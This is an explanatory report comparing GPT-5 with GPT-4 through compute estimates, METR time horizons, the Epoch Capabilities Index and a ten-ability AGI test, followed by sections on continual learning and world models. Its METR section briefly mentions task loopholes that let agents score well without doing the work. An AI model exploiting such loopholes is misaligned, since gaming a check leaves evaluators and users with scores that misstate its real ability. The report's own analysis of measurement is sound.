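The lower figures may also leave out much of what changed. The central estimate of algorithmic progress concerns prediction error in pretraining, which longer reasoning does not reduce. If that estimate is multiplied by Epoch AI's tenfold saving from reasoning techniques, 27 becomes 270, but only for tasks where reasoning helps that much. So someone who forecast "nearly 100 times" could claim to be right about effective compute, but a critic could choose equally defensible inputs and get 10.

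### The length of task

METR gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, usually after timing skilled people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human task time at which the curve shows a 50% chance of success. In 2025, Epoch AI used METR's results to find that this horizon had grown 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It had grown 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and both gains fitted the long-term trend.

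The 25 became 61 a few months later, although neither model had changed. METR (2026) published new estimates in January using a larger set of tasks:

| Set of tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | 5.4 minutes | 138 minutes | 26 |
| Revised, 228 tasks | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 61 |

The first multiple is 25.6 before rounding, in line with Epoch AI's 25. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly to fix confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, and loopholes that let an agent score well without doing the work. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in their spread of difficulty, enough to lower a weak model's result and raise a strong model's.

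The revised estimates have wide confidence intervals, from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In March 2026 it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so 61 is not a final figure either. Still, on any reasonable reading of the intervals, the gain is well over ten times. On this measure, the forecast that GPT-5 would far exceed GPT-4 was clearly right.

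The gain is easy to overinterpret, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of new measurements, breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of these tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures came from random slips at each step, as in the simple model of long tasks described earlier, it would have had mixed results on nearly all the tasks. Many of its failures must therefore come from something about the particular task, so trying again doesn't help.

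The tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a program can check the results. The people METR timed had little background knowledge of each task, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. In METR's tests, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 61-fold gain in software work could therefore accompany a much smaller gain in other work, such as managing a building site.

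### Test scores and the Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks are a poor way to measure how many times better GPT-5 is than GPT-4, because few of them suit both models. The tests that were hard for GPT-3 were nearly useless by the time GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 93% on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, and o4-mini had scored 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

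Epoch AI therefore chose different tests for each generation. AI researchers widely cited these tests at the time, and the older model struggled with them. For GPT-5, they included GPQA Diamond, which has postgraduate science questions, and the hardest level of MATH, which has competition problems. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements in both generations. But choosing tests that the older model did badly on makes a large gain likely, and a test that neither model could do would not have become a popular way to compare them. Some scores for the original GPT-4 did not exist, so Epoch AI used versions from June 2023 and April 2024 instead, which probably makes GPT-5's gain look smaller.

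The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, which lets Epoch AI compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6. Only the differences between scores are informative, because the zero point is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius. The ratio of 150 to 126.2 therefore does not mean that GPT-5 is 19% better than GPT-4.

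GPT-5 scores 23.8 points higher than GPT-4. Epoch AI finds that the best models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year, and that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 equals about four years of progress at the slower rate. Slightly more than half of that gain, 12.4 points, came between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. OpenAI released those two models just over five months apart, and GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

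The index also shows roughly how much size alone was improving models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. That is about 22 times GPT-4's compute and seven times GPT-4.5's, yet Grok-3 scored 139.1, only 1.4 points above GPT-4.5 and within the margin of error. The comparison is not controlled, because different companies built the two models with different data and methods. But it suggests that using seven times GPT-4.5's compute on the older approach would not have produced GPT-5.

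### A divided reception

Opinions of GPT-5 differed sharply when it came out. Marcus and the AI researcher whom Krietzberg quoted were disappointed, and Newport wondered whether AI would get much better, but Epoch AI considered the advance over GPT-4 comparable to GPT-4's advance over GPT-3. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Few people switched to GPT-5 straight from the GPT-4 of March 2023, because OpenAI had released several better models in between. One of them, o3-pro, had reached 147.5 on the ECI in June 2025, so GPT-5 raised the record by only 2.5 points, or about two months of progress at the current rate. GPT-4 scores 8 to 13 points higher than the listed versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Anyone who expected another jump of that size at once was bound to be disappointed, but that disappointment is weak evidence that progress since GPT-4 had been slow.

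### A test of general intelligence with ten parts

The forecast also held that GPT-5 would remain far from human-like general intelligence. Of the measures so far, only METR's involves people, whom it times on a narrow range of work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) proposes a test that compares AI with people across the whole range of thinking. It defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill in each. Marcus is one of the 33 authors, as is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

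The test follows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory over many decades by giving people large numbers of mental tests and grouping those whose scores tend to rise and fall together as measures of one broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten of these abilities and gave each 10% of the total score. A score of 100% means AGI by their definition.

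| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what a positive externality is | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around limited flights and dates | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
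| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Press on a signal; copy text quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

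Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples, and leave a person to judge whether a system can do them, with help from the best benchmarks available at the time. They usually treat a high benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient, because a developer may have trained the model on very similar questions, and they recommend rewording questions to check for this. The test has no fixed set of questions, so it doesn't go out of date when a benchmark does. Two careful graders could reach different totals, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept this drawback.

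GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Seven of those points came from reasoning and six from mathematics, which fits the shift to training models to reason. Another ten came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a model with no image or audio abilities. Those ten points reflect a real increase in versatility, but they don't show that GPT-5 reasons better about what it sees or hears, and it still scored zero on visual reasoning, such as mentally rotating a shape.

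GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 on storage, retrieval or speed. Both models scored zero on every test of storing new memories because of how developers deploy them. Both also scored zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations. GPT-5 may still have hallucinated less than GPT-4, because the scores move in whole percentage points and a partial improvement may not earn one. GPT-5 also failed a card-sorting test in which the player must work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Neurologists have long given this test to patients, and people usually manage it within minutes.

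The scoring also understates the gain. GPT-5 got the maximum ten points in mathematics, so it would have scored no higher if it had been twice as good. A model that started at 27% can improve by a factor of 3.7 at most. The test is therefore unsuitable for checking a claim like "100 times better", though it is suitable for measuring the gap to human ability.

GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean that 57% of the work toward AGI is done. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% overall but get nothing for memory storage, and so have a form of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores. The maximum score represents mastery of everything on the list, which a typical graduate does not have. The examples are in English, and the test leaves out movement and touch because it is meant to assess the mind, not the body. It also does not measure economic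 value, so someone who uses OpenAI's Charter definition of AGI could accept all ten scores and still disagree about how far away AGI was.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of AGI, praises this one for using a list of abilities that psychologists had settled in advance. A company can't drop an ability because its model does badly on it. But the paper points out that the definition does not require a system to cope with conditions unlike those in training, which is different from breadth across ten subjects. The definition also leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted, though most people would expect a well-educated adult to start some things unasked.

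### When strengths may not offset weaknesses

A simple average lets a model make up for a missing ability by being good at something else. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and combines the same ten scores with a stricter formula:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Each s is a score from 0 to 100 for one ability, and p sets how far a strength can offset a weakness. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores matter more. For two abilities with scores of 100 and 0, the result is 50 at p = 1 and 25 at p = 0.5. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so the result is zero. It is also zero for every negative p.

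Fourati's overall measure averages M(p) over p from −1 to 1. His simple average for GPT-5 is 58%, one percentage point above the total in the table.

| Rule for combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% | 2.1 |
| Moderately strict (p = 0.5) | 16% | 50% | 3.1 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% | None |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% | None |
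| Fourati's measure (average over p) | 7% | 24% | 3.4 |

Fourati's stricter measure makes GPT-5 look further from human intelligence than the simple average does, and it also makes GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 larger. The lead grows because the measure penalizes abilities scored at zero, and GPT-4 had four of these while GPT-5 had one. Both parts of the forecast therefore look more accurate under Fourati's measure.

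GPT-5's geometric mean in the table should be zero, not 16%, because its ten scores include a zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation stable. The result depends heavily on that number, and making it a thousand times smaller would halve GPT-5's geometric mean. His overall measure is much less sensitive, and using a true zero would only lower it from 24% to about 22%.

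Fourati also finds that raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30 out of 100 would greatly improve its result. Based on the published scores, the simple average would rise from 57% to 60%, and the geometric mean from zero to 54%. If memory storage is indispensable to general intelligence, this modest advance would matter more than any further gain in mathematics. Otherwise, strict measures such as the geometric mean greatly exaggerate how far GPT-5 is from human-like general intelligence.

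General intelligence probably does not require every ability on the list. A deaf person who scored 100 on the other nine would have a simple average of 90% and a geometric mean of zero, but would still have general intelligence. Results under the strict rules also depend on how finely one divides the list, because with enough subdivisions almost any mind would score zero on something. When Fourati applies a geometric mean within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score for that ability drops from 70 to 19 because it failed the card-sorting test.

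Fourati supports his measure by comparing its results with scores on two other tests. His 24% for GPT-5 is closer than 58% to the model's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions reached about 10% and 18%. His 7% for GPT-4 is likewise closer than 27% to that model's score of roughly 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of varied reasoning problems. But there is no reason to expect percentages on unrelated tests to agree, and easier or harder tests would have produced different matches.

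### Equal weights and single sittings

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether each of the ten abilities should count for 10%. He argues that a slow thinker can still learn and reason, but a system that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. Equal weighting is a strong assumption, even though it looks neutral. He proposes weights based partly on how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in people and partly on which abilities the others depend on. In his illustrative version, reasoning counts for 14%, knowledge and mathematics for 13% each, and speed for 6%.

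Applying these weights to the published scores raises GPT-5 from 57% to about 64% and GPT-4 from 27% to about 30%. This is an odd result for an argument that stresses memory, and it occurs because Reynolds gives memory storage only 7%, less than Hendrycks and colleagues do. His weights rely mainly on data about people, almost all of whom can store new memories to some extent, so the data provide little evidence about a mind that can't. Reynolds describes his weights as a starting point and would like to replace them with evidence from experiments that weaken one ability of an AI system and measure the effect on the others.

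Reynolds's other objection is that the test takes place only once. He imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning, then 30% on similar problems a day later in a new session. Such a drop is unlikely in abilities the model acquired during training if its parameters are fixed, but much more likely in anything it learned during the first session. Reynolds wants testers to also check whether a system's pattern of strengths survives changed conditions, whether it retains what they taught it in an earlier session, and whether it makes fewer errors when given more attempts. These checks would probably make GPT-5 look less human-like, because it lacked lasting learning.

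GPT-5's score thus ranges from 24% to 64% depending on the method, and falls to zero under the strictest rules. None of these methods brings it close to 100%. Equal weights, Reynolds's weights and Fourati's formula all support the forecast that GPT-5 would be far from human-like general intelligence, provided that the ten abilities describe such intelligence fairly.

### After GPT-5

The 57% applies only to GPT-5. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fourati applied his formula to later models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but he used 17 ordinary benchmarks instead of the ten abilities, so those results are not comparable. Progress since August 2025 is easier to follow on the two measures that Epoch AI and METR update.

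Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 on the ECI in November 2025, scoring 153.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 in March 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June, the highest score on Epoch AI's list at the start of September. Claude Fable 5 scored 12.5 points above GPT-5 ten months after its release, about the same gap as between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That is a rate of 15 points a year, roughly the pace set by the first reasoning models. Cheaper models from smaller developers followed closely, and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5 in April 2026.

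Time horizons also kept growing, but METR is running out of tasks to measure them with. In its January 2026 table, Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, had a time horizon of 320 minutes, one and a half times GPT-5's. METR already noted that its revised set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Sixteen hours is about 4.5 times GPT-5's time horizon and 270 times GPT-4's. Until METR builds and times longer tasks, it can't reliably distinguish a model that handles three-day tasks from one that handles three-week tasks.

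## Learning that continues after training

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from new experience after training, and to retain it, without losing what was learned earlier. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both lack this ability, which is why both scored zero for storing new memories. At the press briefing for GPT-5's launch, Altman was more specific than in 2023 about what was missing, and tied the arrival of AGI to continuous learning. Few people dispute that current language models can't learn this way, but there is disagreement about whether AGI requires it and how hard it would be to add.

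### Where new information goes

Suppose an editor tells a chatbot that her magazine never uses exclamation marks. The chatbot's software adds her message to the text of the conversation, and the network reads that whole text each time it produces a token. The instruction affects the answers only through this text, because the network's weights are frozen. When she starts a new conversation, the text no longer includes her instruction, and the exclamation marks may come back.

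The context window is the largest amount of text the network can read at once. If a conversation outgrows it, the software has to drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary. To bring information back, developers commonly have the software save notes to a file and insert them at the start of the next conversation, or search documents or the web and insert passages that look relevant. The second method is called retrieval. Both methods give the model more to read but don't change its weights.

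A model can still adapt considerably within one conversation. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, described writing an essay with a language model one paragraph at a time. Its first suggestions were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it the results. After about four paragraphs, it began to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended.

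### The employee who gets better

Patel's June 2025 essay explains why he did not think AGI was close. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools from language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, which should suit a language model, but he rated the models five out of ten at them. He still employed people for the work. His editors had become very good by noticing small things, thinking about what his audience liked and changing how they worked, without anyone designing a training exercise for each part of the job.

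Patel compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by passing notes between students. A student tries once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends her away, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who has never played either. However good the notes become, no student learns to play from them. Summaries of long sessions have a similar weakness. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo an improvement he and it had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

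He thought that less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear if AI progress stopped altogether. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. For example, after six months as a video editor, it would understand the channel and its owner's preferences as well as a human editor would. He expected models to manage long tasks several years earlier, with even odds that an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028.

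Patel was drawing on his own experience with the models of mid-2025, and he did not measure anything systematically. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people probably learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he saw both as differences of degree. He thought some extra training would fix Patel's podcast tasks, though no company had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. He argued that in most useful work, other weaknesses limit the models first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, agreed with much of the essay but put even odds on this kind of learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI systems to speed up AI research before then.

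### Why new training damages old skills

A developer could keep training the model on whatever it meets at work. The trouble is that each training step changes the weights to reduce the error on the examples in that step, and if old examples are not among them, nothing in the calculation protects old skills. In symbols, a small step on new data changes the weights w by −η∇L_new, where L_new is the error on the new data, ∇L_new is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η is the step size. The error on old data then changes by approximately

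−η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

When the two directions partly oppose each other, their product is negative, so the error on old data rises. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because a network stores most of what it has learned across the same set of weights.

Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting. Lecture slides from the University of Alberta trace the problem to McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 work on networks that were tiny by today's standards. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that it is just as inevitable in large language models. The same article contrasts these networks with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly.

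IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the usual remedies into three kinds. Replay mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training. Regularisation limits how far important weights can move. Dynamic architectures add new parts to the network for new skills. All three have drawbacks. Replay needs the old data or a good substitute, limiting changes to weights leaves less room for new learning, and a network that grows with every skill gets more expensive to run.

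Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that developers usually add a lot of new data by discarding the old network and training another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a language model. Scaling does not remove this problem. A model with 100 times the training compute may start with more knowledge and make better use of its context window, but it still stops changing when its developer freezes the weights, and replacing it costs more.

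### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Another obstacle, besides forgetting, is what Dohare and colleagues call loss of plasticity. The team, which included Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, showed that a network trained for long enough gets worse at learning new things. This can be a problem even when the network doesn't need to keep its old skills.

Their main experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired 1,000 of its categories, which gives about half a million possible tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 small images, going through the set 250 times, and then tested it on 200 others. They then continued training from the same weights on the next pair. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

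On early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, with ordinary training, it performed about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which is a much simpler model. An earlier version, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reported a fall from 89% to 77%. Many of the units (artificial neurons) in such networks had become inactive or nearly identical to one another, leaving fewer useful parts for training to adjust.

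Continual backpropagation is the team's remedy. Backpropagation is the standard calculation of how each weight should change to reduce the error. The new method keeps it and also resets a few little-used units as training goes on. To choose them, it keeps a running score u for each unit:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × (sum of |w|)

Here h is the unit's output and the w's are the weights on its outgoing connections. A unit whose output is usually near zero, or whose outgoing weights are small, gets a low score because it has little effect on the rest of the network. The method resets such a unit by giving it new random incoming weights, so that it can detect something new, and setting its outgoing weights to zero, so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. Because zero outgoing weights also give the unit the lowest possible score, the method protects it from another reset for a set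 number of steps, 100 in the ImageNet experiment.

Continual backpropagation rarely resets units. In a second experiment, a network learned 100 categories of small images, which were added five at a time, and the method replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 steps. Once all 100 categories were in use, a network that had learned them gradually by ordinary methods was 5% less accurate than one trained on all of them from scratch. Continual backpropagation eliminated this deficit and reached 76% accuracy on all 100 categories.

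The team also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, using an algorithm that developers have used to train language models from human feedback. Even when the ground's friction stayed constant, the robot trained with the standard algorithm improved for about 3 million training steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. With continual backpropagation and a mild penalty on large weights, it kept improving for the full 50 million steps.

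The paper's abstract claims that only methods that keep injecting random variety maintain plasticity indefinitely, but one of its results seems to conflict with this. On the ImageNet tasks, a simple penalty on large weights, which involves no randomness, kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. It worked less well for the ant. Researchers are also still studying why networks lose plasticity. Prakash, He and colleagues found in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that before a network fails on a new task, the error surface becomes flat in most directions, so ordinary training gets little information about which way to move.

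These experiments provide little evidence about forgetting. In the ImageNet test, the team never went back to old pairs, and in the second experiment they deliberately kept training on the old categories so that forgetting would not confuse the results. They also did not use a language model, because a systematic study would have needed many training runs that cost millions of dollars each. Continual backpropagation therefore answers one of the two technical objections to lifelong training, in networks much smaller than GPT-5.

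### The big world argument

Sutton and Khurram Javed, his former student, think a company cannot avoid these problems by training a model on nearly everything before release. Their "big world hypothesis", which Javed presented at a seminar of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, or Amii (2023), is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent cannot store the best response to every situation, so it has to approximate. An approximation that suits this week's situations may suit next week's badly, so the agent does better if it keeps revising it. The argument holds even if the world follows fixed laws, because the agent's own circumstances change.

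Larger computers may not help. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes in its discussion of the hypothesis that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to learn. It contrasts that hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, which holds that models converge on a shared description of reality as they grow. If they do, an agent trained on rich enough simulations could go straight into the real world and cope.

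Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalized the big world hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger!*. They treat the agent as a small program running inside a larger computation, the environment. Such an agent always has less capacity than its environment, and they show that it does worse if it stops learning, however large it is. This result depends partly on their choice of measure. They score an agent by how much continued learning reduces its prediction error, compared with a copy that has stopped learning. An agent that has stopped learning scores zero by definition, so the proof does not show whether such a model would be good enough for a job.

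The hypothesis also leaves open where an agent must store what it learns. It supports the case for an agent that keeps adapting, but a language model with a growing file of notes does adapt to some extent. Concluding that the weights must change requires a further argument, such as Patel's, that notes are a poor substitute.

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab, a Toronto company, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. Sutton called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, said it needed fundamentally new ideas. The company aims eventually to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts.

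Oak Lab takes its name from OaK, a design that Sutton set out the year before and that Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises. Every part of an OaK agent keeps learning, and the agent also learns a separate step size for each weight. This could help with forgetting, because weights that matter for old skills can change slowly while others change quickly. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, Oak Lab's first research post applies the idea to noisy experience. Standard training adjusts all the weights in response to each error, so the network learns noise along with useful patterns. In the company's own tests, its method adjusted mainly the weights that helped prediction, and it learned a pattern that standard training failed to pick out from the noise.

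In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called the remaining problem, catastrophic forgetting, "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. His claim goes beyond the published experiments, which tested plasticity. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, covered a lecture he gave that May and still listed learning without forgetting among the technical problems researchers had to solve before they could build OaK.

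### Whether notes and long context are enough

Other people think that the weights may not need to change at all. Patel sets out their case fairly in the 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Models need vastly more examples than people do during training, but the developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The user needs the model to learn well within a session, and models have been getting better at this as developers do more reinforcement learning. Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. If a model could read a full record of those six months before each task, it might not need to store any of it in its weights.

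Someone who reads or hears 150 words a minute for eight hours takes in 72,000 words a day, or roughly 96,000 tokens. Six months of this comes to about 12 million tokens, while a context window of one million tokens would hold about ten working days. A standard transformer compares every token with all earlier ones, so 12 times the text needs about 144 times as many comparisons. Newer designs reduce this computation considerably. Most of what an employee hears is also not worth keeping, and good notes could be far shorter. But video fills a context window much faster than text, which matters for Patel's video editor.

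Retrieval makes the store of notes almost unlimited, but it only helps when the software finds the right passage. An experienced editor can sense that a joke will fall flat without looking anything up, and may be unable to write down how she knows. Frequent retraining could put this sort of skill into the weights. In Kokotajlo's scenario, developers fine-tune a model every week, and eventually every day, on data that increasingly comes from its work. Companies already do something like this slowly for general knowledge, releasing updated models every few months. Teaching a model the habits of one office is harder, because the developer would have to train a separate version for each customer or else stop a shared model from revealing one customer's affairs to another.

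Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given two reasons for not worrying much about models' inability to keep learning after training. In August 2025 he said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", as Transformer reports. In February 2026 he told an interviewer that he doubted it was necessarily needed, though he added, "we don't know yet". He also raised the possibility that leaving it out might be one way to make AI systems safe. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told the company that customers trust a model with fixed weights because it should work today as it worked yesterday, whereas one that kept learning could treat different users differently. GPT-5's inability to learn is therefore partly a choice that suits its developer, although catastrophic forgetting would make it hard to build a model that kept learning.

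Amodei runs a company that sells frozen models, so he has an interest in their being good enough. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted more boldly that somebody would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Patel had been more cautious in December 2025, writing that a company would probably release something in 2026 and call it continual learning, and that this would be real progress, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. He also posed a dilemma, reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), about companies paying for special training on web browsers, spreadsheets and other software. If models would soon learn on the job, this training was pointless, and if they wouldn't, AGI was not imminent. The dilemma is too neat, because a company may want the revenue from a trained skill now even if it expects a better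 method in two years. Still, it shows why it is odd to call a system nearly human when its developer has to train it on each tool in advance.

The case of Patel's video editor suggests a test that both sides could accept, which is to compare how much an AI system and a new employee improve over the same six months of work and feedback. The system could keep any notes during that time. If it improved as much as the employee, it would not have needed a change in its weights to learn the job.

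### Experiments on language models

Several groups have tried to build models whose weights keep changing after training. In late 2025 Google published a framework called Nested Learning and a trial model, Hope, whose parts update at different speeds. The fast parts handle the immediate text, slower ones capture more stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. This resembles the brain's division between quick and slow memory. Google reported that Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and answered more common-sense questions correctly. It also beat some rival designs at finding one fact hidden in a long text. According to Goodhart, these results do not solve forgetting, but they suggest that updating parts of a model at different speeds can reduce it. Finding a fact in a long document is also much easier to test than getting better at a job.

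Skills that a model loses during fine-tuning may return. Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) describes the technology company's research on evolution strategies, a method that makes small random changes to a model's weights, tests the changed versions, and moves the weights towards those that score best. Other researchers had found that this method caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Cognizant trained a model on a number puzzle called Countdown and tested its older skills throughout training, not only at the end. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 8 percentage points and then returned almost to its starting level. The company calls this temporary drift, and has added a rule that keeps the weights closer to their starting point. It concludes that continual fine-tuning is now realistic for working systems, but a recovery during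 training on one puzzle is limited evidence for that. A deployed model would face a long series of different tasks, and a later recovery would not help a user who needed the model's common sense during the drop.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) went furthest, giving an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its weights, its marked answers and the means to run itself. The model had to work out why it was failing and edit the weights directly, without the usual training calculation. It tried its edits on practice problems and submitted those that worked. One edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on problems it had not seen, and accuracy rose throughout eight consecutive sessions. In another experiment, the model repaired a damaged copy of itself that could solve almost nothing, restoring more than 80% of the original accuracy on unseen image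 tasks.

The smaller models in one family either made no edits or damaged themselves, and only the largest succeeded. If other groups can repeat this, it weakens the claim that continual learning needs a discovery separate from scaling. But the test covered only eight sessions, while Dohare and colleagues found that plasticity disappeared over 2,000 tasks, and better scores on one set of problems do not show that a model has kept its other abilities. Liu's model also had marked answers to learn from, while a video editor may have only a client's remark that the last cut felt slow.

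## A model of the physical world, and planning with it

Marcus wanted world models at the core of any trustworthy AI, and LeCun has built his research programme around them. Both think a language model learns how people write about the world without learning enough about how the world behaves. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026) reports that LeCun told students in Paris in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. In WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), Eric Xing, president of an AI university in Abu Dhabi, compares the problem to swimming, which nobody learns from theory alone. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that language models have absorbed an enormous amount of writing about cars and still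 can't drive one.

The complaint could mean that text lacks the necessary information. Writers leave out what readers already know, so "she slid the mug across the table" gives no speed, weight or friction. The complaint could also mean that predicting words is the wrong training task, because a network can do it well without organising its knowledge in a way that is useful for planning. Developers can address missing information by adding video and continuing to scale, but more data may not be enough if the training task is wrong.

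### From prediction to action

A world model takes in the current state of a situation and a proposed action, and predicts the next state:

ŝ_next = f(s, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, f is the model, and the hat marks a prediction. Feeding the prediction back in with another action gives a forecast two steps ahead, and so on. A planner, separate from the world model, tries many actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

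Suppose you want to slide a mug 60 cm across a table to a friend, and the far edge is 70 cm away. You consider three pushes, and expect a soft one to move the mug 35 cm, a medium one 55 cm, and a hard one 80 cm, which would put it on the floor. The medium push would get closest, 5 cm short, so you choose it. The table is stickier than you expected, and the mug stops at 50 cm. You see where it stopped and plan a 10 cm nudge from there.

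To push the mug, you needed a rough estimate of distance, but not a prediction of the pattern of foam on the coffee. A language model can provide the useful information that a hard push might send the mug over the edge. To plan the push, it would also need to predict roughly how far the mug will slide, then revise that prediction based on where it stopped.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

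LeCun proposes an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, such as a patch of video. A JEPA model predicts the embedding of input it has not been given, whereas a video generator predicts the pixels and a language model predicts the words.

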